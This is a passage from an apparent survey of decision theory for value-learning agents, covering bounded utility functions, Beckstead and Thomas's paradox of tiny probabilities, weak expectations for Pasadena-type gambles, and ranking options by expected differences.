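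The bounding curve must be applied to the utility of each outcome, before averaging over outcomes or moral theories. Baker considers applying the curve to each moral theory's score for a whole option instead. This works if the score is infinite, because the curve has a limit there, but it fails if the score is an undefined expectation, because the curve then has no input.

A curve that always rises preserves each hypothesis's ranking of outcomes that are certain but changes its ranking of gambles. Someone who uses it can still believe that the millionth life matters as much as the first. Russell distinguishes bounding how good things are from bounding the utility that guides choices under risk, and the curve can bound that utility without bounding how good things are. One strange result is that the agent can choose an option that every one of its hypotheses ranks lower. Suppose every hypothesis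 in the pool values cakes in direct proportion to their number. They all rank an even chance of 3,000 cakes above 1,000 cakes for certain. But if the value of a cake is 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 after the curve is applied and the certain cakes are worth 0.99995, so the agent chooses the certain cakes.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that bounded and unbounded utility functions both have drawbacks. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering new deals, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. After accepting 50,000 deals, you die that night, holding a ticket that had a probability of less than 10⁻²¹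 of giving you 10^50,000 years.

Each deal looks better than the last, yet the final one looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** However good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a probability, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better.
- **Timidity.** A slight fall in the probability of some payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
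- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. A chain of such improvements leads from certainty to any positive probability, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning, so the theory is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it reasonable to take that option more seriously given the drawbacks of timidity and recklessness.

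An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility function is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. If utility has no upper limit, then for any payoff x and any probability p, some payoff y has U(y) greater than U(x)/p, so a chance p of y is better than x for certain. If utility has an upper limit, some payoff is so close to it that no larger payoff is worth a small extra risk.

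The curve U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100) shows where the agent stops. With x in years of life, the successive tickets are worth:

| Years | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Expected utility | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.631 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

The agent accepts three deals and refuses the fourth. If we replace 100 in the formula with 10²⁰, it accepts 21 and refuses the next.

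The same formula shows how quickly caution grows. An agent that has x units and can double them will accept a risk of losing everything of up to

1 / (1 + e^(x/100)).

Suppose an agent has the bounded utility function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100) and can gamble everything it has for a chance to double it. The largest risk of losing everything that it would accept is 48% if it has 10 units, 27% if it has 100, and about 1 in 22,000 if it has 1,000. An agent that values every unit equally would accept a risk of up to 50% in each case. At 1,000 units, a bigger prize would barely raise this limit, because U(1,000) is already within 1/22,000 of the maximum.

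### What timidity costs

One might defend the agent on the grounds that even a small risk to something enormous is serious, so Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the possible loss is small and unlikely. A raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify the machine to save 10,000, but it then has a 1% chance of failing when activated and saving only 999. That seems an obvious improvement. The next modification raises the number saved if the machine works to 100,000 and lowers the number saved if it fails to 998. After 1,000 such steps, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and nobody if it fails. On a timid theory, this final machine can be no better than the original, in which case at least one of the steps is not an improvement, even though each step multiplies the number of lives likely to be saved by ten and reduces the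 number saved in the unlikely event of failure by only one.

Bounded utility also makes the agent's choices depend on things that it cannot affect. Suppose it applies the curve U(x) to the total number of happy lives in the universe. An unreachable galaxy will contain 1,000 happy lives with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. The agent can create a trillion lives here in exactly the cases in which the distant lives exist. Or it can create 1,000 lives with probability 0.00001, in cases in which they do not. The expected utilities are

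a trillion lives, probability 0.2: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

1,000 lives, probability 0.00001: 0.20001 × (1 − e^(−10)) = 0.2000009,

so the agent chooses the far smaller chance of far fewer lives.

Learning a fact about distant things, even with certainty, can change a value learner's choice. Suppose the learner gives equal credence to a cake hypothesis and a pie hypothesis, applies the bounding curve to both, and can make either ten cakes or one pie. Ten cakes add 0.095 under the first hypothesis and one pie adds 0.01 under the second, so it makes the cakes. If it first learns that a distant galaxy already contains 1,000 cakes, ten more add 0.000004, so it makes the pie.

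Russell answers that unbounded utility has a version of the same problem. Let W be a lottery that creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A separate coin toss determines how two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on W. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7, 15, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, so W is better than either because it gives one more life at each probability. If distant lives do not affect how we should rank local options, W here and a copy of W in a far galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create the same number of lives as the two copies of W. So anyone who thinks that only the number of lives matters, and who ranks W above X and Y, must let distant lives affect local choices in some cases. This weakens the objection to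 bounded utility, although Beckstead and Thomas could still say that the dependence bounded utility produces is unusually extreme.

Bounds also produce extreme attitudes to risk at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the bound, the agent will refuse to accept one more second of misery on tails in exchange for raising the prize on heads to 10⁸⁰ years.

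A bounded utility function makes the agent risk-seeking about large losses. If x deaths have a utility of −(1 − e^(−x/100)), 1,000 certain deaths have a utility of −0.999955. A gamble that kills a billion people with probability 0.99995, and otherwise nobody, has an expected utility of about −0.99995, which is slightly higher, so the agent takes the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound on value especially hard to believe, since further years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

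An agent with bounded utility may still bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the records are right, the world's total value is already near the bound, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer helping a few people if the conspiracy theory is true to helping everyone if the records are right, because help makes much difference only in the first case.

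Defenders of bounded utility can point to problems with the reckless alternative. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, as long as it thinks an infinite payoff better than a finite one and accepts a simple form of dominance. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs, even as the chance of success shrinks. Recklessness also implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes, and the proof does not assume expected utility theory.

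Neither defenders nor critics of bounded utility can rely much on intuitions about numbers like 10⁸⁰. The doubts that Russell and Isaacs raise about our aversion to long shots apply equally to our sense that the devil's deals keep getting better. But an agent with bounded utility can at least always rank its options, which an agent with unbounded utility and a broad prior can't always do.

### How a curve compares hypotheses

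Baker tests a bounded curve on two choices under moral uncertainty. The curve is U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. U(x) is almost equal to x for small values and never goes beyond −100 or 100. In the first case, an agent is almost certain of a moderate theory but has a little credence in one with enormous stakes:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.00001) | Average without the curve | Average with the curve |
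|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

Without the bounding curve, the high-stakes theory outweighs the other and the agent chooses B. The curve reduces a utility of 1,000,000 to 100, so the agent chooses A. It would still choose A if the original utility were infinite.

In the second case, both theories have high stakes:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.49) | Theory 2 (credence 0.51) | Average without the curve | Average with the curve |
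|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Option B | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

The theories are about equally credible, and ten times as much is at stake under Theory 1, so A seems clearly right. But the curve turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into almost exactly 100, and the agent chooses B.

Baker notes that a different curve would reverse this verdict but not remove the general problem. If we replace 100 with 100,000 in both places in the formula, the agent chooses A in both cases. But if we then multiply all the stakes in the second case by 1,000, it chooses B again.

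To stop a hypothesis with credence c from outweighing an ordinary difference of d units, the bound must be below about d/c. If d = 10 and c = 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 10¹⁰ units. A bound that high barely affects everyday choices, which is a good reply to examples where the agent becomes cautious after a few hundred cakes. But no finite bound is low enough for every possible c, and the lower the designer sets it, the sooner the agent stops noticing real differences in stakes.

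### Who sets the bound

A person with bounded utility can say that the bound is part of what they care about. A value learner is supposed to learn what other people care about, but people's choices among ordinary outcomes cannot reveal a bound. So the designer sets the bound, or at least the prior over bounds, and it most affects the choices with the least evidence to guide them.

The people an agent serves may also value something without limit. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's point that one can always consider more "sweet little orphans" who would benefit from a decision, and that each matters as much as the others. If people think this, an agent that considers only bounded hypotheses has ruled out the correct one from the start. A bounded curve has a similar effect. A hypothesis cannot cancel the curve by assigning larger values, because the result always stays within the curve's limits.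 If people complain that the agent is too cautious with large numbers of lives, it can change its credences, but that will not make it less cautious.

A defender of bounded utility might answer that people with unbounded utility functions would be irrational. Baker sets out the argument that no moral theory worth considering is unbounded, because a moral theory's value function is one that an agent could fittingly adopt as its own utility function, and rational utility functions are bounded. Baker replies that it seems rationally permissible to value each happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk. Even someone persuaded by the arguments for bounded utility can't be certain of them, and so must give unbounded theories some credence.

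### Uncertainty about the bound

The designer could let the agent learn where the bound is. Suppose every hypothesis has the form

S × (1 − e^(−x/S)),

which values x cakes at almost exactly x when x is much smaller than S, and never reaches S. All the hypotheses are bounded and they nearly agree about small numbers of cakes. Give a credence of 1/2 to S = 2, 1/4 to S = 4, 1/8 to S = 8 and so on. The average value of x cakes is then

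(1 − e^(−x/2)) + (1 − e^(−x/4)) + (1 − e^(−x/8)) + …

This average is finite for every x, but doubling x adds a new term, 1 − e^(−x), and leaves the others unchanged. When x is large, each doubling therefore adds almost 1, so the average has no upper limit. The agent is certain that utility is bounded, yet it acts on an unbounded utility function. Under that function, a gamble that gives 2^(2ⁿ) cakes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has infinite expected value.

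The average stays bounded if the expected value of S is finite, for example if the credences are proportional to 4⁻ⁿ. The designer could also divide each hypothesis's utility function by its S, which gives them all a bound of 1 and keeps the average bounded whatever the credences are. But then the first cake is worth only about 1/S, so hypotheses that assign more value to large numbers of cakes have less influence on ordinary decisions.

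### Uncertainty about whether to bound

Suppose the agent in the first of Baker's two cases is unsure whether so much caution is correct. It divides its credence between the plain rule, which averages values directly, and the curved rule, which applies the curve first. The plain rule gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 15, while the curved rule gives them 9.97 and 5. If the agent averages these scores, weighted by its credences, it chooses B only if its credence in the plain rule is at least about one half.

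Swamping still occurs, but now among the hypotheses about how to handle uncertainty over value, because the plain rule's score for B grows with the stakes. If the high-stakes theory values B at 10¹² instead of 10⁶, a credence of one in two million in the plain rule is enough to favor B. If the theory values B at infinity, any positive credence is enough.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a related conclusion without comparing stakes between theories. They assume that the agent and each theory it considers rank simple gambles by expected utility. They also assume that the agent ranks one option at least as high as another if every theory does, and strictly higher if at least one of those theories also ranks it strictly higher. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 then implies that the agent's utility function is a sum of the theories' functions, each multiplied by a positive constant. If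 one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, unless another theory's function cancels it. Without such a cancellation, an agent with any credence in a reckless theory must itself be reckless.

A bounded utility function avoids this conclusion by violating the assumption about agreement, as in the choice between 1,000 cakes for certain and an even chance of 3,000. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their conclusion may be a reason not to use expected utility for moral uncertainty at all.

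Baker mentions that the defender could hold that no further norms tell us what to do when we are unsure about decision theory itself. On this view, if a bounded rule is correct, the agent should follow it, whatever credence it gives to other rules. Baker says this view needs an argument. It is more natural for a machine than for a person, since a designer can write the bounded rule into the program without representing it as something the agent might doubt. This reliably stops the regress and keeps every expected value finite. But the designer has then decided how much risk the agent should take with other people's values, and nothing the agent learns about those people will change that decision.

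## Weak expectations

An agent that uses weak expectations values a gamble at the amount that its average utility per play would very probably be close to if it played often enough. This method changes the kind of average the agent uses but keeps the utilities the same, whereas a bounded utility function makes every expected value exist by changing the utilities.

### What the axioms leave open

In the Pasadena gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even. Terrence Fine proved in 2008 that an agent can give this gamble any finite value and still satisfy a standard set of axioms for expected utility.

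This is possible because the axioms relate gambles only through finite mixtures. For example, the Pasadena gamble gives an even chance of 2 units or of the gamble that remains after a first toss of tails. An agent that values the whole gamble at 100 must value the remainder at 198, since half of 2 plus half of 198 is 100. Splitting off more tosses gives more equations like this one, but each leaves a remainder with infinitely many possible outcomes, whose value can be chosen to make the equation hold. No finite mixture connects the Pasadena gamble to the Altadena gamble, which pays one unit more in every case, so the axioms even allow the agent to prefer the Pasadena gamble.

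Hájek and Nover replied in *Complex Expectations* (2008) that this result counts against the standard axioms, and asked for new ones. Easwaran suggested in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) that the long-run results of playing a gamble repeatedly may also constrain what a single play is worth.

### Two ways for an average to converge

Write Aₙ for the average payoff of n independent plays. If a gamble has a finite expectation μ, the weak law of large numbers guarantees that, for every margin δ greater than zero,

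P(|Aₙ − μ| ≥ δ) → 0 as n grows.

A throw of a fair die has an expectation of 3.5, and the average of repeated throws converges in probability to that value. The average of 100 throws, for instance, is within 0.5 of it more than 99% of the time.

The strong law concerns a single infinite series of plays. With probability 1, the running average converges to μ, so for any margin, there is a play after which the average always stays within that margin of μ.

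An average can converge in the weak sense and still stray from its limit infinitely often. A lamp that flashes in minute n with probability 1/n, independently of all other minutes, behaves similarly. In any particular late minute it is almost certainly dark. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, and because the flashes are independent, this implies that the lamp flashes infinitely often with probability 1.

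Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, explain that a gamble's average payoff over repeated plays converges to a finite number with probability 1 exactly when the gamble has an ordinary finite expectation. The strong law therefore cannot give the Pasadena gamble a value. Easwaran showed that its averages still converge in probability to ln 2, and called such a limit the gamble's weak expectation. The Altadena gamble has a weak expectation of 1 + ln 2, which correctly makes it one unit better.

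The Pasadena averages behave like the lamp. As Sprenger and Heesen note in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* (2011), Easwaran also proved that if the game is played forever, the average will, with probability 1, take arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. Occasional huge payoffs cause these swings. On play n, a payoff of more than n units shifts the average by about 1 or more. The expected number of such payoffs is about 0.5 between the thousandth play and the millionth, and about 0.6 between the millionth and the trillionth. They never stop, but they become so rare that after any given large number of plays, the average is probably near ln 2.

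Easwaran argues for using the weak expectation as the gamble's price because an agent who keeps buying the gamble for slightly more has "a very high probability of ending up behind", while one who keeps buying it for slightly less will very probably end up ahead. Easwaran concludes that the weak expectation should also guide a single play.

However, the probability rises extremely slowly. In a million Pasadena plays, there is an 11% chance that at least one payoff exceeds 500,000 units in size, enough to shift the average by 0.5 on its own. In a trillion plays, the chance of a payoff larger than half a trillion in size is still 5.5%. It takes about 10⁵⁸ plays to bring the chance of such a shift down to 1%.

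### When a weak expectation exists

Vallentyne and Lauwers give the exact condition, which comes from textbooks on probability. A gamble with payoff X has a finite weak expectation v if and only if both of these hold:

- **Thin tails.** t × P(|X| > t) tends to 0 as t grows.
- **A convergent cut-off mean.** If every payoff larger than t in size counts as 0, the mean of X tends to v as t grows.

When the tails are thin, the chance that at least one of n payoffs exceeds n in size is at most n × P(|X| > n), which tends to 0. The variance of the average of the payoffs no larger than n in size also tends to 0. The overall average therefore stays close to the cut-off mean, and it converges if the cut-off mean does.

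The Pasadena gamble passes both tests. The coin lasts beyond toss k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so at t = 2ᵏ/k the tail product is

(2ᵏ/k) × 2⁻ᵏ = 1/k,

and it stays below 2/(k + 1) until t reaches the next payoff. The cut-off means are the partial sums of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which tend to ln 2.

Raising the cut-off adds terms in order of payoff size. This answers Nover and Hájek's objection about the dropped stack of cards, because the order in which someone picks up the cards doesn't change the sizes of the payoffs. It also solves a problem for value learners, since two programs that list the same possibilities in different orders will calculate the same weak expectation.

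The St Petersburg gamble fails both tests. It pays more than 2ᵏ units with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the tail product is 1 at every payoff, and the cut-off mean rises by 1 with each further payoff. To find how its averages behave, we can use a more general version of the weak law from *A proof of the weak law of large numbers* (2023), in which the cut-off b may grow faster than the number of plays. Take b = n log₂ n. The chance that any of n payoffs exceeds b is at most

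n × 2/b = 2/log₂ n.

The mean square of a payoff cut off at b is at most 2b, so the variance of the total, divided by b², is at most

n × 2b/b² = 2/log₂ n.

Both tend to 0, so the total is very probably close to n times the cut-off mean, with an error that is small compared with b. The cut-off mean is about log₂ b, which grows like log₂ n, and so does the average payoff. No fixed price is therefore fair for a series of every length. The average payoff is roughly 10 units after a thousand plays and 20 after a million, rising by about one unit each time the number of plays doubles.

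Two other gambles have undefined expected values only because of their tails. In one, a coin toss decides whether the agent wins or pays a St Petersburg prize. In the other, the payoff follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with density 1/(π(1 + x²)).

| Gamble | Tail product | Cut-off mean | Finite weak expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | tends to 0 | tends to ln 2 | ln 2 |
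| St Petersburg | stays between 1 and 2 | grows without limit | none |
| Win or pay a St Petersburg prize | stays between 1 and 2 | 0 | none |
| Cauchy | tends to 2/π | 0 | none |

Lecture notes by Zhou contrast the Cauchy distribution with a symmetric gamble that barely meets the tail condition for a weak expectation. The size of the gamble's payoff exceeds t with probability e/(t ln t), so t times this probability is e/ln t, which tends to 0 as t grows. The gamble's ordinary expectation is undefined, but its weak expectation is 0.

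### How little the condition covers

Few gambles have a weak expectation but no ordinary one. Suppose P(|X| > t) shrinks like 1/tᵃ. If a is greater than 1, the ordinary expectation exists, and if a is 1 or less, the tails are too thick for even a weak one. To have only a weak expectation, a gamble needs tails very slightly thinner than 1/t, like those in Zhou's example.

Weak expectations also require gains and losses to offset each other. If no payoff is negative and the ordinary expectation is infinite, the cut-off mean grows without limit as the cut-off rises. Weak expectations therefore give no finite value to a St Petersburg number of cakes, to the divergent sum of amplifications, or to a constant reward with an unknown discount factor.

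Weak expectations also fail under the conditions of de Blanc's theorem, although this is an inference from his proof. The proof shows that there are infinitely many hypotheses about an untried action, each with a probability p and a utility u such that p × |u| is at least 1. Since the probabilities shrink to 0, |u| must grow without limit. When t is just below one of these values of |u|, the tail product is at least about 1. Such values of t can be arbitrarily large, so the untried action has no finite weak expectation.

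Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), reaches a similar result from a model of the distant future. In this model, civilisation spreads into isolated clusters, each of which is at least as likely to found a new cluster in a given period as to die out. The average year in a cluster may be good or bad. Wilkinson approximates the total value v by a distribution with density

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5), for positive constants a and b.

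The model's tail product grows like the square root of t, so the model has no weak expectation. It is speculative, but an agent that gives it any positive credence has similar tails in its prospects for the future as a whole, whatever the agent does. Wilkinson concludes that weak expectations cannot rank any of the options we actually face.

### From many plays to one

In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Alexander would not use weak expectations for single plays without further information.

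A gamble can have a higher weak expectation than the Pasadena game and still usually leave the player behind after a very large number of plays. We can construct one by changing only the signs of the Pasadena payoffs. The player loses if the first heads comes on any of the first ten tosses and wins if it comes on any toss from 11 to 534. We choose the later signs so that the sum converges to 1. The weak expectation is then 1, which is higher than the original game's. But the player loses in 1,023 plays out of 1,024, and will usually still be behind after 10⁵⁰ plays.

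Ordinary expectations can also be far from the typical result, as in a lottery with one enormous prize. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms support using an ordinary expectation in a single choice, without relying on repetition. Fine showed that similar axioms do not support any particular value for the Pasadena gamble, so the case for valuing it at ln 2 depends on the long-run argument.

Sprenger and Heesen object to that argument itself. A high probability of ending up behind determines the price only if the agent may ignore the unlikely outcomes in which it doesn't. But if it may ignore any sufficiently improbable set of outcomes, it can choose which set to ignore. In a single Pasadena play, if the agent ignores all the losses from toss 22 onwards, which have a total probability of about one in three million, the gamble is worth plus infinity. If it instead ignores all the wins from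 toss 21 onwards, which have a total probability of about one in 1.6 million, the gamble is worth minus infinity. Sprenger and Heesen apply the same reasoning to the average of n plays, which has an undefined expectation however large n is.

A defender might insist on ignoring large gains and large losses evenly. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this assumes what the defender has to prove, namely that one way of ignoring outcomes is better than the others.

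Sprenger and Heesen do find a role for weak expectations if utility is bounded. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and each player has a continuous, increasing and bounded utility function for money. They prove that the price each player would put on the average payoff of n plays tends to the weak expectation as n grows. For large n, the average is very probably close to the weak expectation, and when it isn't, bounded utility limits how much difference this can make.

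The players may still disagree about a single play. A player with the utility function tanh(x) values one Pasadena play at about $0.34, and a player with 100 × tanh(x/100) values it at about $0.69. Both would pay about $0.69 for the average of enough plays.

This is less useful to a value learner than it may appear. If the agent's utility is bounded, its ordinary expected values already exist. The theorem is also about the average payoff, but an agent that makes the same choice many times receives the total. Sprenger and Heesen point out that their players need not agree on a price for the total.

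Vallentyne finds weak expectations compelling in general, but Lauwers accepts them only for single-stage lotteries, not for compound lotteries, whose prizes are further lotteries. One might hesitate over the compound case because the Pasadena payoffs can be regrouped into finite lotteries that are each worth at least 2, yet the whole still has a weak expectation of about 0.69. Their joint paper extends weak expectations to infinite values, intervals and differences between options.

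### Principal values

Easwaran's later paper, *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), proposes a rule that covers more gambles. It assigns a gamble its principal value, which is the limit of its cut-off mean, whether or not the gamble has thin tails. The rule applies only if the gamble also meets a technical condition called stability. Wilkinson shows that the rule gives a value to the model of the distant future that has no weak expectation.

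The coin toss between winning and paying a St Petersburg prize shows why the limit alone is not enough. Its cut-off mean is 0. Adding one unit to every payoff should raise the value to 1, but it also makes each loss slightly smaller than the matching gain. A rising cut-off therefore includes each loss before the matching gain, so the cut-off mean keeps jumping between about 1/2 and 1 and never converges. This would be a serious fault in a value learner, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

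Without thin tails, there is also no long-run argument for the price. The Cauchy distribution has a principal value of 0, but the average of a million Cauchy payoffs has the same distribution as a single payoff. An agent that pays 0.1 per play has about a 53% chance of a net loss, whether it plays once or a million times.

Cutting gains and losses off at the same size also needs a defence. If we keep Pasadena losses up to t and gains up to t², the mean tends to 1.5 × ln 2, or about 1.04, instead of 0.69. Wilkinson notes that Alexander and Easwaran have both raised the worry that the choice of cutoff is arbitrary. In defence of a similar rule, Wilkinson argues that a gamble whose payoffs are symmetric around some value should be worth that value, which only a symmetric cutoff guarantees. This is plausible for symmetric gambles, but it is a new principle about value that repeated play does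 not establish.

### Repeated choices under one true utility function

The long-run argument assumes that the plays are independent. A value learner's uncertainty about outcomes may fit this assumption, but its uncertainty about value does not, because the correct value hypothesis is the same in every decision.

Suppose an agent does not know what a cake is worth. For each positive integer n, it has credence 2⁻ⁿ in the hypothesis that each cake is worth 2ⁿ/n units if n is odd, or −2ⁿ/n units if n is even. These are the probabilities and payoffs of the Pasadena gamble, so the weak expectation of a cake is ln 2. On Easwaran's argument, an agent that gives up 0.8 units per cake should almost certainly have a net loss if it bakes enough of them.

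But the same hypothesis is correct for every cake the agent bakes. The average value per cake is therefore 2 units if the hypothesis with n = 1 is correct and −2 if the hypothesis with n = 2 is correct, and no hypothesis makes it 0.69. If the agent gives up 0.8 units for each cake, it comes out ahead if and only if the correct n is odd. The probability of that is 2/3, however many cakes it bakes.

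If outcomes are uncertain too, the average over many independent repetitions converges to the action's expected value under the true hypothesis, if that value is finite, rather than to the average across hypotheses. This conclusion about value learners is an inference from the assumptions of the two laws, not a result from Easwaran's papers or those of his critics.

The same is true when the average across hypotheses is an ordinary expectation, but an agent can defend that average in other ways, such as by appeal to axioms. For a pool of hypotheses like the one in the cake example, the main argument for the weak expectation no longer applies.

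Weak expectations are easier to defend when they apply to outcomes under one hypothesis at a time. Suppose one hypothesis in a finite pool has a credence of 10⁻⁹, and that under it, an action's outcomes form a Pasadena gamble, with a fresh series of coin tosses each time the agent acts. The agent could value the action under that hypothesis at ln 2, the gamble's weak expectation, which adds about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the credence-weighted average. It could then rank its actions even if each carried some chance of the gamble.

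However, some uncertainty about outcomes is shared across decisions. For example, an unknown hazard rate is the same in every decision, so an agent that acts a thousand times under it has sampled only one rate.

Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart can also change the answer. Dietrich and Jabarian, who study decisions that involve both, find that several versions of expected value maximisation recommend different choices. With weak expectations, the difference can be large even when every version gives a finite number. Suppose an action leads to outcome n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After outcome n, the agent has a credence of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ in a hypothesis on which the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n, and a credence of 2⁻ⁿ in one on which it is a loss of (2ⁿ − 1) × 2ⁿ/n.

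Dewey's formula averages the hypotheses within each outcome first. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, so the action is worth 0. But if we treat the outcome and the hypothesis as a single draw, the weak expectation is ln 2. Each loss is much larger than the gain it offsets, so a cut-off that keeps the gains for the first N outcomes keeps the losses for only about the first N/2. The gains with no matching loss contribute about

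1/(N/2 + 1) + … + 1/N,

which tends to ln 2. Weak expectations do not depend on the order in which a program lists the possibilities, but they can still depend on whether the program averages over hypotheses first.

One might reply that Easwaran's repeated plays are imaginary anyway. We could imagine a long series of agents with the same credences, each with its own true utility function drawn at random according to those credences. Their average result would converge to the weak expectation. But no single agent would receive that average, whereas one agent could in principle collect the payoffs from a long series of coin tosses.

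The reply is stronger for a designer who builds many value learners for different people, since the correct function may differ from one person to the next. The designer would still need a common unit for adding up the results. People's values also resemble one another, so the draws would not be fully independent. Even with a million agents and fully independent draws, there would be an 11% chance that a single person's gain or loss shifted the average by more than half a unit.

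## Ranking options by differences, dominance or infinite numbers

Two options can both have undefined expected values even though one is exactly one unit better than the other in every state. An agent can rank them by calculating the difference between them instead of valuing each on its own. It does not need to bound its utility function or imagine repeated plays.

### Adding up the differences

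Mark Colyvan first suggested that where expected values fail, decision theory should rely on dominance: if one option is better in every state, choose it. His *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) proposed a more general rule. For options A and B,

RE(A, B) = Σ P(s) × [U(A, s) − U(B, s)], summed over all states s.

A is better if the sum is positive and worse if it is negative, provided the sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* extends the rule slightly by also allowing differences of plus or minus infinity.

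The standard test case is the Altadena game, which uses the same coin as the Pasadena gamble and pays one unit more whatever happens:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | … |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | … |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The differences, weighted by probability, sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the Altadena game is one unit better, even though neither game has an expected value.

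The rule also ranks some options that dominance leaves unranked. Suppose another game pays 1 unit less than the Pasadena gamble if the first toss is heads and 3 units more otherwise. Neither game is better in every state, but the expected difference is −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 1, so the new game is better. Similarly, adding one unit to every St Petersburg prize makes that gamble one unit better, and doubling every prize makes it infinitely better.

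### Choices that leave the tail alone

This is a real help to a value learner whose options all carry the same remote chance of an extreme outcome. Take the baking agent, with its credence of 10⁻⁹ in the unbounded hypothesis. Suppose that, however many cakes it bakes today, there is a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a St Petersburg number of extra cakes will arrive later. Baking one cake and baking ten then both have infinite expected value. But the extra cakes are the same in both cases, so they cancel out under the unbounded hypothesis, leaving a difference of 9. Under the bounded hypothesis, the difference is about 0.499. In total, ten cakes are better by about

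(1 − 10⁻⁹) × 0.499 + 10⁻⁹ × 9 ≈ 0.499,

and nearly all of this comes from the hypothesis the agent believes.

Differences also help with amplifications, which made one cake and ten cakes both worth infinity. The value of ten cakes minus the value of one has an expectation of positive infinity, because every amplification ranks ten cakes higher. The choice of zero point no longer matters, since any constant added to a utility function cancels when the agent subtracts.

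However, the amplifications must all favor the same option. Suppose an agent can make either a cake or a pie, and gives some credence to amplifications of both a cake hypothesis and a pie hypothesis. The cake amplifications contribute plus infinity to the difference and the pie amplifications contribute minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. If only the cake hypothesis has amplifications, an agent that is almost certain that only pies have value will still make the cake.

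Colyvan's rule also requires each state to have the same probability whichever option the agent chooses. Meacham gives an example where this fails. You can bet either 2 units or 1 unit that a friend's coin will land tails. If you make the big bet, your friend will toss a coin that lands tails two times out of three. If you make the small bet, your friend will toss a fair coin. The big bet is better, with an expected gain of 2/3 against 0, but the formula can't compare the bets because it needs a single probability for tails.

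In Dewey's formula for value learners, too, the probability of a history depends on the agent's action. A designer can avoid this dependence by defining a state as a complete account of what would follow each action. The deterministic environments in a universal prior are states of this kind. But comparing differences doesn't solve the problem de Blanc found, because some of these environments yield their enormous utilities for only one of the two actions.

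### Matching outcomes by rank

Colyvan's rule cannot compare Altadena with Pasadena if a different coin decides each game. A state then consists of a result for both coins, and the possible differences between the two games' payoffs have no upper or lower limit. But using separate coins does not change the chance of any prize in either game, so it is odd that the ranking disappears.

Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory lines up the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compares outcomes of the same rank. Let q(x) be the utility found a fraction x of the way through an option's probability distribution, so that q(0.5) is its median. The difference between A and B is then

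∫ [q_A(x) − q_B(x)] dx, taken from 0 to 1.

At every rank, Altadena's payoff is one unit higher than Pasadena's, so Altadena is one unit better whichever coins decide the games. Comparing by rank also works for the two bets on a friend's coin, because the options no longer need to share a set of states.

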